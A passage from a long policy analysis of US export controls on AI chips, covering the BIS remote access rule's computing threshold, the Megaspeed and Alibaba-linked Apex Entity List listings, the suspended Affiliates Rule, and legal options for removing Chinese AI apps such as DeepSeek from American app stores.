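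The official explanation is consistent with this. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to stop circumvention through "data centers in third countries". ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Wiley also concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without completely overturning it.

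A Chinese company can therefore still rent a large block of chips in the United States without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24. American sites might count towards the threshold if a provider links them to foreign ones, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

Treating American data centres differently makes some sense, because the government can inspect them, demand their records and order them to stop serving a customer. It cannot easily do any of this in Malaysia. But without the 2024 proposal, American cloud companies have no general duty to verify a foreign customer's identity, so the rule requires more customer checks for data centres abroad than for those in the United States.

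### What fits under the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

757 H100s fall just below the limit and 758 just above it. The number is the same for the H200, which calculates at the same speed, and 333 for the newer B200. At $2 an hour per chip, renting 758 H100s for a year would cost about $13 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

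DeepSeek used more chips than this for V3. Its 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of 32 million, nearly three times the limit. But TPP measures how fast chips can calculate, and a company with fewer chips can simply run them for longer. V3's pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours:

2,664,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,515 hours ≈ 146 days

A company that stayed just under the threshold could therefore have trained V3 in about five months instead of two. Larger runs take much longer. V3's training got 343 trillion operations a second out of each chip, and at that speed 758 chips would need:

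10^26 ÷ (758 × 343 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 12 years

for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. The same calculation for other DeepSeek models gives:

| Training run | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|
| R1, starting from V3 | 8 days |
| V4-Flash, pre-training | 111 days |
| V3, pre-training | 146 days |
| V4-Pro, pre-training | 1.2 years |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP | 12 years |

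The threshold allows the training of a strong model of late 2024 but not the biggest training runs of 2026. It also allows plenty of research, because many of the innovations Barnett studied needed only a few chips. A Chinese laboratory could test new ideas on rented Nvidia chips and do the final training run on whatever chips it has at home.

As algorithms improve, the same 758 chips will be able to train better models. In a year they can perform about 8.2 × 10^24 operations, a twelfth of 10^26. Once better methods have cut the cost of training twelvefold, a company could stay under the threshold and match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2026 within a year. How soon that happens depends on the pace of improvement:

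| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the threshold allows it |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.2 |
| 3-fold | 2.3 |
| 6-fold | 1.4 |

The slowest rate may be the most realistic for a company that never uses more than 758 chips, because some of the most valuable methods help only in large training runs. A company that also has a big cluster in China, or learns methods from companies that have one, could improve faster.

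BIS could keep the same models out of reach by lowering the threshold, but the lower threshold would soon restrict ordinary business. If software efficiency triples each year, the threshold would have to fall to about 250 H100s after one year and 84 after two. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it would have to fall to 21 after two years, fewer than three standard servers hold. BIS has less need to lower the threshold if the aim is to preserve an American lead rather than to deny China a particular ability.

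The threshold also affects training more than inference. A company that serves a chatbot can rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres. Training a single model across ten sites is much harder, and connecting the sites could make them "linked". This difference may shrink, because methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, published in 2023, let distant groups of chips train the same model while communicating far less often.

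### How much Chinese companies rent

No reliable total exists for the computing involved. BIS did not quantify it when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

Individual deals give some idea of the scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At the B200's TPP of 36,000, that is about 83 million, seven times the threshold. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent was the main user of some 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka:

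15,000 × 36,000 = 540 million TPP

This arrangement is 45 times the threshold. Its combined TPP is also larger than that of the 100,000 Chinese chips that serve Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, if those chips resemble Huawei's Ascend 910B. Both deals would now need a licence to continue, unless the companies used the chips only for recommender systems.

Many customers rent far less than the threshold. In 2024 Reuters found tender documents in which at least 11 Chinese state-linked organisations sought American chips or AI models through cloud services. Shenzhen University, for example, had spent about $28,000 on an Amazon account with access to A100s and H100s.

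The business now at risk gives a rough idea of the total. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's work. At $2 an hour, that would pay for:

$12.58 billion ÷ $2 ≈ 6.3 billion chip-hours

or about 240,000 H100s for three years. Newer chips cost more to rent, and some of the contracts may cover other things or belong to customers outside China, so this is no more than an order of magnitude. Still, it suggests that Chinese companies were renting, or planning to rent, hundreds of times what the threshold allows at a single site.

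The chips Chinese companies rent abroad are separate from those smuggled into China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be about a million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including their share of server and cooling power. If the estimate is even half right, losing foreign data centres would hurt Chinese AI but leave it with a lot of American hardware.

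### Expected effects

The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign chips. Six extra months matter because training methods alone improve by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 in that time, at a yearly rate of threefold to sixfold.

That forecast is better read as a worst case because it says "entirely". Moonshot could still rent below the threshold, rent in the United States, use a foreign data centre that gets a licence, or train on chips in China. The forecast also comes from people whose identity and interests are unknown.

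AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and keep inference abroad. That fits the threshold, which constrains inference less than training. A Chinese developer can also publish a model's weights and let foreign companies run the model for their own customers, so that nobody provides computing to a Chinese company.

The move would put training, Chinese developers' hardest work, on Huawei's chips, which already run models well for users but have proved much harder to train on. Developers without enough Nvidia chips at home would have to solve that problem quickly. The rule would affect those with smuggled chips or licensed H200s much less.

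### Objections to the rule

Lawler argued for new legislation by telling Congress that existing controls don't apply to remote access. If so, BIS may not have the power to regulate it, which is a problem for defenders of the rule. BIS calls its new provision "a logical extension of existing controls", and this seems sound for new chips, because BIS is regulating shipments according to what the buyer will do with the goods, as it has done for decades with goods that might end up in weapons programmes.

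Chips already in place are a harder case. An operator that rented chips to Tencent before November and still does hasn't exported anything or changed how it uses them. That may explain why BIS threatens to restrict such operators' future supplies instead of forbidding the service. The threat could still be effective, since few data centres can do without new chips for long.

Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deals with Chinese customers "significant but contestable". These statements matter because operators had relied on BIS's advice that renting was not an export. If officials tried to punish those deals, the operators would have a good argument that they had followed the law as BIS explained it.

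A lawsuit against the rule would be difficult, though, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual court review of federal regulations. A challenger would probably have to show that BIS had acted entirely outside its legal powers or violated the Constitution. The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt about those powers.

Enforcement may be a bigger weakness. BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2024, and they already had to check American goods of every kind. An inspector can count the chips in a building but can't see who is using them. A Chinese company could rent through a new Singaporean firm with an obscure owner, just as distillers use resellers to reach Claude. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that BIS has to enforce. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never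 seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

Large-scale renting is nevertheless easier to police than smuggling. A cluster of several thousand chips needs a big building, a lot of electricity and a customer who pays millions of dollars a month, all of which leave records. If a violation comes to light, the operator can cut the customer off, whereas nobody can recall a chip that has been smuggled to Shenzhen. The rule also gives foreign governments a reason to help, because the Bureau of Industry and Security says it will consider import restrictions or new chip licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. It says it will also consider Entity List designations for people and companies involved in evasion.

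The rule will also cost American companies and their customers money. The $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled business is about five times what Nvidia earned from licensed chip sales to China in the quarter that ended in October. But most of it would have gone to the cloud companies rather than to Nvidia, and over several years. As long as AI companies elsewhere are short of chips, Nvidia can probably sell them the ones that Chinese tenants would have used. A Malaysian data centre built for a Chinese customer can't replace that customer so easily, especially now that its suppliers need a licence for every shipment of advanced chips. American cloud companies in Malaysia don't have that problem, so they may gain some of the business.

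Critics also argue that export controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei. This argument is strongest when applied to renting. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips keeps writing software for them and paying foreign companies, and the US government can end the arrangement at any time. The US loses that influence once the company has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips.

Much of the shift to Chinese chips was under way before November. DeepSeek was already adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, and Beijing was restricting H200 imports. Developers continued to rent American chips because Huawei could not supply enough good ones. The new rule gives them another reason to switch but does not increase Huawei's output. For the next year or two, the lost computing power is therefore likely to matter more than the added incentive to switch.

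### China's response

BIS announced the rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the United States was abusing export controls and interfering in trade between Chinese and foreign companies. It promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

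The ministry didn't say what the countermeasures would be. With the two leaders about to meet, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, this left room to bargain. China's most powerful option is to restrict rare earths again. It suspended its last controls on them in the truce that shelved the Affiliates Rule, and the remote access rule could become part of a similar deal before the February deadline.

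Beijing could also replace some of the lost computing power without retaliating, by letting in the roughly 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Their combined TPP is about 9.5 billion, almost 800 times the new threshold.

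## Megaspeed, Apex and the problem of subsidiaries

Four days after the remote access rule took effect, BIS added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The main target was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out. American investigators suspect it of passing some of the chips to China. BIS also listed one of Megaspeed's customers, Apex Enterprise Solutions, which belongs to Alibaba.

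| Company | Country in the entry | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International | Singapore | Rents out Nvidia chips |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Megaspeed's parent company |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed customer |
| MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiaries |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Megaspeed subsidiary |

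The listings took effect on 23 November, when BIS filed the rule, and the Federal Register published it two days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Goods already in transit on 23 November can still arrive under the previous rules until 23 December.

BIS gave the same reason for all seven, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips to unauthorised users or uses. Bot Mutiny pointed out that BIS did not say any diversion had taken place. BIS can list an entity on the basis of a significant risk alone.

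BIS also didn't explain how the companies were connected, though their listed addresses give some clues. According to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026), two of the Malaysian companies share all three of their addresses, and the other uses the next unit number in the same commercial complex in Johor.

These were the first additions to the list in more than 13 months. The previous batch, of 29 entries, took effect on 8 October 2025. A rule the following month only removed names, and Reuters found in June 2026 that BIS had added no names since October. 日本時事新聞 then checked the titles of BIS's 2026 rules and found only two others about the list, both of which removed names.

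### The investigation and the replies

The Department of Justice (2026) gave a history of the case in a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. As of 24 November, Bot Mutiny had found no reports of charges against Megaspeed.

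Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). If each chip cost $50,000, including a share of the server, that would be about 92,000 chips.

A larger figure of $13.3 billion comes from internal records that Reuters reviewed. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) says the total covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions in 2024 and 2025. It includes about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. It probably counts some chips more than once, for instance when a customer's deposit helped to pay for a purchase, so it doesn't measure how much hardware Megaspeed bought.

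Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows American and local law. On 12 November it said it had hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance. Comparing a full count with the import records would provide good evidence on whether chips had gone missing, although the firm works for Megaspeed.

Liang (2026) reported in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* that Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Alibaba promised to use all legal avenues. Its denial does not directly contradict BIS, which alleged a risk of diversion. Alibaba would need a unanimous vote of the committee to get Apex off the list.

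Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country did not want companies to use it to evade American controls. But Singapore enforces its own laws, and its investigation is separate. Wong said the authorities had already investigated Alice Huang and found no basis for further prosecution, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The chips had only passed through Singapore. Singapore has asked Washington for more information.

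### Smuggling, foreign sales and renting

Reports about Megaspeed often mix up three kinds of business, which American law treats differently:

| Business | Where the chips are | Who has them | When a licence became necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling into China | China | Any company | October 2022 |
| Selling to a Chinese company abroad | Malaysia, for example | A subsidiary of a Chinese company | November 2023 |
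| Renting to a Chinese company | Malaysia, for example | A company that isn't Chinese | November 2026, for large amounts of computing |

Megaspeed's suppliers could therefore have broken the rules even if no chips reached China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was really based in China, the suppliers needed a licence for every advanced chip they sent it after November 2023. That helps explain why American investigators are looking into its ownership as well as its chips.

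Megaspeed's ownership is hard to follow. The company began as 7Road International, the Singapore offshoot of a Chinese games company. It changed its name in March 2023, when ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Alice Huang is also known as Huang Le. A new company, Swiftdata, took full ownership that November, the same month the licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad took effect, though the timing may be a coincidence. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the only director of both Swiftdata and Megaspeed, but a company's director does not necessarily control it.

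**The May 2026 guidance.** For about a year, exporters were unsure whether they still needed a licence to sell chips to Chinese companies outside China. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into another section of the EAR. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it was unclear whether the older requirement still applied. BIS promised a regulation to settle the matter but had not published one a year later.

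On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the 2025 announcement was itself a rule and so could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. The decision had little practical effect because the office can't make BIS enforce anything.

BIS finally answered the exporters on 31 May. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, explain that the older requirement had applied all along. Anyone selling advanced chips needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Until further notice, BIS let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they already had, but it did not define the term. A seller accused over a shipment made during that year could still argue that the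 requirement had been unclear.

Apex is a simple case under this test. Its ultimate parent, Alibaba Group Holding, is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou, so Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell Apex even one H100. Apex could rent thousands of H100s from Megaspeed without a licence, provided that Megaspeed wasn't Chinese too.

The financing makes it harder to tell renting from buying. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to $474 million in advance on 18 June, according to Singapore corporate records cited in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment to Apex as security.

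A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the money was a deposit. This could be innocent, because new cloud companies often wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips. But a deposit also means that Alibaba may have supplied much of the money for the chips before Megaspeed had any of them. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apex's deposits in the Megaspeed records had reached $3.6 billion by the end of 2025.

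The EAR's licence requirements depend on who receives the goods rather than who pays for them. If Speedmatrix had defaulted and Apex had taken the pledged servers, that transfer to a Chinese company would probably have needed a licence.

### What the listing adds

Megaspeed had already lost its main legal supply of chips. Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the November rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any company in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand that was not headquartered in the United States. BIS reviews applications under that rule case by case, but the listing makes a licence much harder to get. The listing also applies if Megaspeed opens a data centre in another country, and it binds every supplier, whereas Nvidia's "no sell" list is only company policy.

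The listing also covers ordinary goods that large clusters need in steady supply, such as American-made processors and spare parts. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 6 per cent of the chips would fail in a year, though not all of them would need replacing. Without replacements, Megaspeed's data centres could therefore keep running for years, but with fewer and fewer working machines.

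The listing may not cover every chip made abroad, because BIS left out the footnote that extends many listings to foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether BIS could stop Megaspeed from buying any AI chips without it, since Nvidia has them made in Taiwan. BIS rejected this, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). A Commerce official said that other regulations already put all AI chips shipped abroad under BIS's control.

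If the official is right, the missing footnote makes no difference for AI chips, because the listing applies to anything already subject to the EAR. The missing footnote still matters for ordinary equipment made abroad, such as networking chips.

The listing also does not ban renting. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) notes that it restricts supplies to the companies, not remote access to chips they already have. Under the remote access rule, BIS can threaten to cut off future supplies, but that does little to deter a company it has already cut off.

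### Why related companies escape

A listing applies only to the company it names, so BIS had to list the Chinese chip designer Sophgo's companies individually in January 2025, in a rule with 16 entries. Inspur's subsidiaries stayed off the list for two years after their parent was added.

BIS may have left the same kind of gap with Megaspeed. The company had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets in 2024, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026), and BIS listed four of them. Unless Megaspeed has closed or sold the other three, they can still buy ordinary American goods without a licence, as long as the goods aren't really for a listed company.

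BIS tried to solve this problem with the Affiliates Rule of September 2025. Under this rule, Entity List restrictions automatically apply to a company if listed companies own at least 50 per cent of it, directly or indirectly. The rule adds their stakes together, even if the owners are unrelated. The Treasury uses a similar test for its sanctions.

Suppose that three shareholders own a Malaysian data centre company:

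- a listed server maker, with 30 per cent
- a listed chip designer, with 25 per cent
- an unlisted pension fund, with 45 per cent

Neither listed company has a majority, but together they own:

30% + 25% = 55%

The data centre company is therefore restricted, even though BIS has never named it. If the two owners' entries have different terms, the stricter ones apply. So if only the chip designer's entry has footnote 4, the footnote also applies to the data centre company.

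The restriction also passes down to the next level. If the data centre company owns half of a software firm, the software firm is restricted as well, because its half-owner is. Yet the two listed companies' combined interest in the software firm is only:

55% × 50% = 27.5%

The test is easy to escape with a small sale of shares. If the server maker sells 6 per cent of the data centre company to the pension fund, the listed owners are left with 24 and 25 per cent, or 49 per cent together. The data centre company and the software firm are then free of the restrictions. An exporter that knows a customer has a listed shareholder must find out the exact percentage, or get a licence if it can't. Finding the percentage is hard where companies don't have to disclose their owners.

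The rule would have simplified the Megaspeed listing. Swiftdata owns all of Megaspeed, so listing Swiftdata alone would have covered Megaspeed and every subsidiary Megaspeed owned at least half of. The rule would not have restricted Alibaba, because restrictions pass only from owners to the companies they own. Alibaba can still receive licensed H200s, and its other subsidiaries are no more restricted than before.

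### A rule suspended for rare earths

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and was in force for only six weeks. On 9 October, China announced much wider controls on rare earth exports. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November.

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025) reports that China suspended its October controls worldwide and also agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. These licences effectively removed some controls that China had maintained since 2023. The United States therefore also got relief from older Chinese restrictions in exchange for suspending a new one of its own.

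The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Four days earlier, BIS filed the *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which moved the date to 10 January 2027. This two-month extension, after a one-year suspension, leaves the rule available as a bargaining chip. The rule will return automatically unless BIS acts again, and Megaspeed's unlisted subsidiaries would then face the same restrictions as their parent.

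### Whether listing intermediaries works

Listing an intermediary such as Megaspeed should be quick because the legal standard is low. A criminal case needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is hard to get when the evidence and suspects are abroad.

BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 but didn't list it until 17 months later, after a scandal at Nvidia had drawn attention to the company. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that many departments had wanted the listing but "Commerce had the pen". Other departments can't publish a listing themselves, as the withheld listing for DeepSeek also shows. President Trump defended the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as careful not to upset China. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, proposed forcing Commerce to decide on Megaspeed within 30 days.

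Listings are also more precise than country-wide rules. Listing Megaspeed puts most of the burden on the companies under suspicion, while the country-wide licence requirement delays even companies in Malaysia that have never dealt with China. If BIS could identify intermediaries reliably and early, it would have less need for country-wide rules.

A new company can take over a listed one's business, which weakens the Entity List. Megaspeed took its present name in March 2023 and was importing Nvidia chips by late June 2024, about 15 months later. Apex received its first big deposit 11 months after it was created. Both periods are shorter than the 17 months between the inspection and the listing, so a replacement could have been in business before BIS listed the original.

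Smaller buyers have used front companies to get around listings for much longer. In 2014, BIS listed a Pakistani organisation that buys for the country's missile and drone programmes. Ten years later, BIS was still listing the organisation's front companies, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

The Affiliates Rule would not stop this either. If the people behind Swiftdata set up a new company and own it themselves, no listed company has a share in it. BIS did not list any individuals in November, so the new company would not meet the 50 per cent ownership test.

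BIS can also list an address, which affects any company that uses it. Three of the 29 entries in October 2025 were addresses. Listing an address could catch a new company in the same Johor complex, but it could also hurt innocent neighbours. Reporters from The Straits Times who visited Swiftdata's registered address in Singapore found an interior design firm.

A replacement for Megaspeed would be harder to hide than a front company buying drone parts, because it would need hundreds of millions of dollars, a data centre with a lot of power and a supplier willing to sell tens of thousands of chips to a firm with no history. Nvidia and the server makers could refuse such orders until they knew who the final customer was. A listing would be more useful to BIS if it also made these suppliers check who the final customer was when the next unknown company placed an order.

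Prosecution is slower than adding a company to the Entity List, but it can imprison the organiser, who is harder to replace than a company. An organiser who remains free can register a new company when the old one is listed. The Justice Department says it has charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

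## Removing Chinese AI apps from app stores

In late January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot became the top free app in Apple's American store. Nearly all Americans get their phone apps from Apple or Google, so DeepSeek would lose its easiest route to American users if both companies removed its app. Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would not require them to remove it, because the list restricts what others may supply to a company, not downloads of the company's software.

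Zhipu's Entity List listing did not effectively block American access to its technology. News reports sometimes misstate what a listing does. For example, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios, describes a listing as effectively blocking American access to a laboratory's technology without a licence.

### Why Huawei's phones lost Google's store

Huawei looks like a counter-example. The US Commerce Department put the company and more than 70 affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019 (Soo, South China Morning Post), and Huawei's new phones lost access to Google's app store.

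Android, the operating system on Huawei's phones, comes in two parts. The basic system is open source, so Huawei could keep using it after it was added to the Entity List, as Fortune (2019) explained. Google's own apps, including its Play store, belong to a separate package called Google Mobile Services, which phone makers must license from Google. Supplying that package for a new phone would have meant exporting American software to a listed company. According to PhoneArena's *Google finally opens up about having its apps banned*, Huawei could no longer license the package.

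Phones Huawei had already sold kept the store, and a temporary licence from Commerce let Google keep updating them until August 2020. Lester (2019) reported in *Google confirms no app support for future Huawei devices* that Huawei would still launch expensive new phones in Europe, but without many popular apps. Google also warned owners against installing its apps from other sources. In a post reprinted in CnTechPost's *Google warns users of risks of sideloading its apps on Huawei devices* (2020), it said such copies would be unreliable and might have been tampered with.

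Huawei needed Google's software to make its phones attractive, but DeepSeek has no comparable need because its customers already own phones from Apple, Samsung and other companies that are not on the Entity List. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, is a closer precedent. Commerce added it to the list in December 2020, and its app for flying drones stayed in Apple's American store for years afterwards, though Android users had to get it from DJI's website.

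A listing could still make an app harder to maintain. Developers build iPhone apps with Apple's programming tools, which are free, but Apple doesn't let others redistribute them. Like Nvidia's CUDA, the tools therefore probably remain subject to the EAR, and Apple might need a licence to give DeepSeek a new version of them. Apple or Google could also decide that dealing with a listed developer wasn't worth the trouble. Either problem could eventually push DeepSeek's app out of the stores, but only as a side effect of the listing. Officials who want the app removed have more direct powers.

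### Emergency powers against WeChat and TikTok

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block dealings with foreign companies. In August 2020, President Trump used it against TikTok, the video app owned by China's ByteDance, and WeChat, the messaging app owned by Tencent. The Commerce Department then prohibited a list of transactions, including distributing either app through an American app store. Courts stopped both bans before they took effect.

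WeChat's users won on free-speech grounds. In September 2020 Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco, found that the app was effectively the only means of communication for many Chinese speakers in the United States. She wrote that the government had shown that China posed a general threat, but had offered little evidence that banning WeChat for everyone would address it. She suggested keeping the app off government devices instead.

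Courts decided the TikTok cases based on two exceptions in the 1977 act. The president may not use the act to regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or to restrict the import or export of "informational materials", such as publications, films and photographs. Congress added the second exception in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. It also bars indirect restrictions.

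The government argued that it was regulating business services, such as hosting and app distribution, not users' videos. Judges in Washington and Pennsylvania rejected this argument because cutting off those services was meant to stop Americans from exchanging videos on TikTok. President Biden revoked both of Trump's orders in June 2021.

DeepSeek would have a weaker claim to these exceptions than TikTok had. A conversation with a chatbot is hardly a personal communication in the usual sense, because only one person takes part. The chatbot's answers are text, which is informational material, but it writes each one on request. The Treasury's sanctions rules limit the informational materials exception to works that already exist in full when the transaction takes place, and a court that followed the same reading might leave the answers unprotected. The exception more plausibly covers DeepSeek's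 open weights, because they are a finished file that anyone can copy, like a published book. The president might therefore be able to use emergency powers against DeepSeek's app but not against the model it runs on.

### The 2024 TikTok law

Congress avoided the exceptions by passing a separate statute in April 2024, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) describes how the law works. It forbids companies to provide services that "distribute, maintain, or update" a covered app in the United States, unless the owner sells it in a way that ends the foreign adversary's control. There are two ways for an app to come under the law:

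1. The act itself names ByteDance and TikTok, so it covers every app that either of them or their subsidiaries operate.
2. The president can designate another app if a foreign adversary controls the company behind it and the app poses a significant threat to national security. The company must operate an app on which people generate, share and view content, and have more than a million monthly users.

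The penalty falls on the app stores and hosting companies. It can reach $5,000 for each American user who gets or keeps access to the app through the violation. TikTok had 170 million American users, so in theory:

170 million × $5,000 = $850 billion

Even an app with a million users could cost a store $5 billion.

TikTok and a group of its users challenged the law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. President-elect Trump asked the Supreme Court to delay the ban, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*. On 17 January 2025 the court upheld the law without dissent and without mentioning Trump's request.

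The next evening, TikTok shut itself down in the United States, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores along with ByteDance's other apps, including Gauth, an AI homework helper. The United States has therefore already forced a Chinese AI app out of its app stores because of who owned it.

TikTok was running again by 19 January, after Trump promised not to enforce the law immediately. It returned so quickly that many users had not had time to miss it, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). The app stores did not restore it until 13 February, after the attorney general had assured them that they would not be punished. For nearly four weeks, Americans who already had TikTok could use it but not update it or download it again. TikTok also began offering Android users a download from its own website.

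Trump kept postponing enforcement, although the law allowed only a single extension of up to 90 days. The dispute ended on 22 January 2026, when a joint venture took over TikTok's American business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15 per cent of it. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent at which the law would treat the venture as controlled from China.

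The law doesn't fit DeepSeek well. DeepSeek is based in China and surely has more than a million users worldwide, but the law was written for social media, where users see each other's posts, and chatbot users mostly see what the model writes. If DeepSeek's app let users share conversations with each other, the government could argue that the law applies, but that would stretch the definition. The president would also have to notify the public and report to Congress at least 30 days before designating the app, and the ban would begin 270 days after the designation. ByteDance's chatbots don't require this process because the law already covers ByteDance by name.

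### The Kaspersky ban

Commerce has a more suitable power, which Trump created by executive order in May 2019, the same week the department added Huawei to the Entity List. Under it, the department can prohibit Americans from buying or using information technology supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if the technology poses an "undue or unacceptable" risk. In 2021 Biden directed Commerce to consider the risks of foreign-owned apps, and the department later added criteria for judging them to its rules.

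Commerce first used this power to ban a company's products in June 2024, when it acted against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and receives constant updates from its maker. Commerce concluded that the Russian government could exploit this access to steal data or install malicious code. It barred Kaspersky from making new sales to Americans after 20 July and from sending them updates after 29 September. Americans could keep using the software without penalty, but antivirus software soon becomes much less effective without updates.

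On the day it announced its ban on Kaspersky software, the Commerce Department also announced that it was adding two Russian Kaspersky companies and a British one to the Entity List for cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities. If a listing could keep a company's software out of American computers, the department would not have needed the separate ban.

In October 2024, Google removed Kaspersky's apps from its store worldwide and disabled the company's developer accounts. Google cited Commerce's restrictions in general, so it is hard to tell whether the Entity List listing alone would have made it act. The removal went further than Commerce's ban, which protected only Americans.

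Kaspersky closed its American business but still reported record worldwide revenue of $822 million for 2024.

Commerce could apply this power to DeepSeek's app, its website and the service it sells to software developers. It could also cover other companies' products that contain DeepSeek's models, as it did with products that had Kaspersky's software built in. DeepSeek would have a chance to respond before a final decision, which it doesn't get under the Entity List procedure.

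The Kaspersky case is an imperfect precedent for a chatbot. An iPhone app has far less access to a device than an antivirus program, so Commerce would have to base its case mainly on the information people type into the chatbot. Commerce's power also comes from the 1977 emergency act, so the act's exception for informational materials limits it too. That exception was a much smaller obstacle in the Kaspersky case because customers were buying a security tool. Courts can also review this kind of ban in the ordinary way, unlike an Entity List decision. DeepSeek's American users could ask a judge whether Commerce had gone beyond the act, as TikTok's users did in 2020.

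### Bans on government devices

So far, American action against DeepSeek's app has mostly followed Beeler's suggestion about WeChat. The US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek in January 2025, and Texas banned it from state government devices at the end of that month. New York and Virginia soon did the same. A government needs no special power to do this, because it is deciding what to install on its own equipment.

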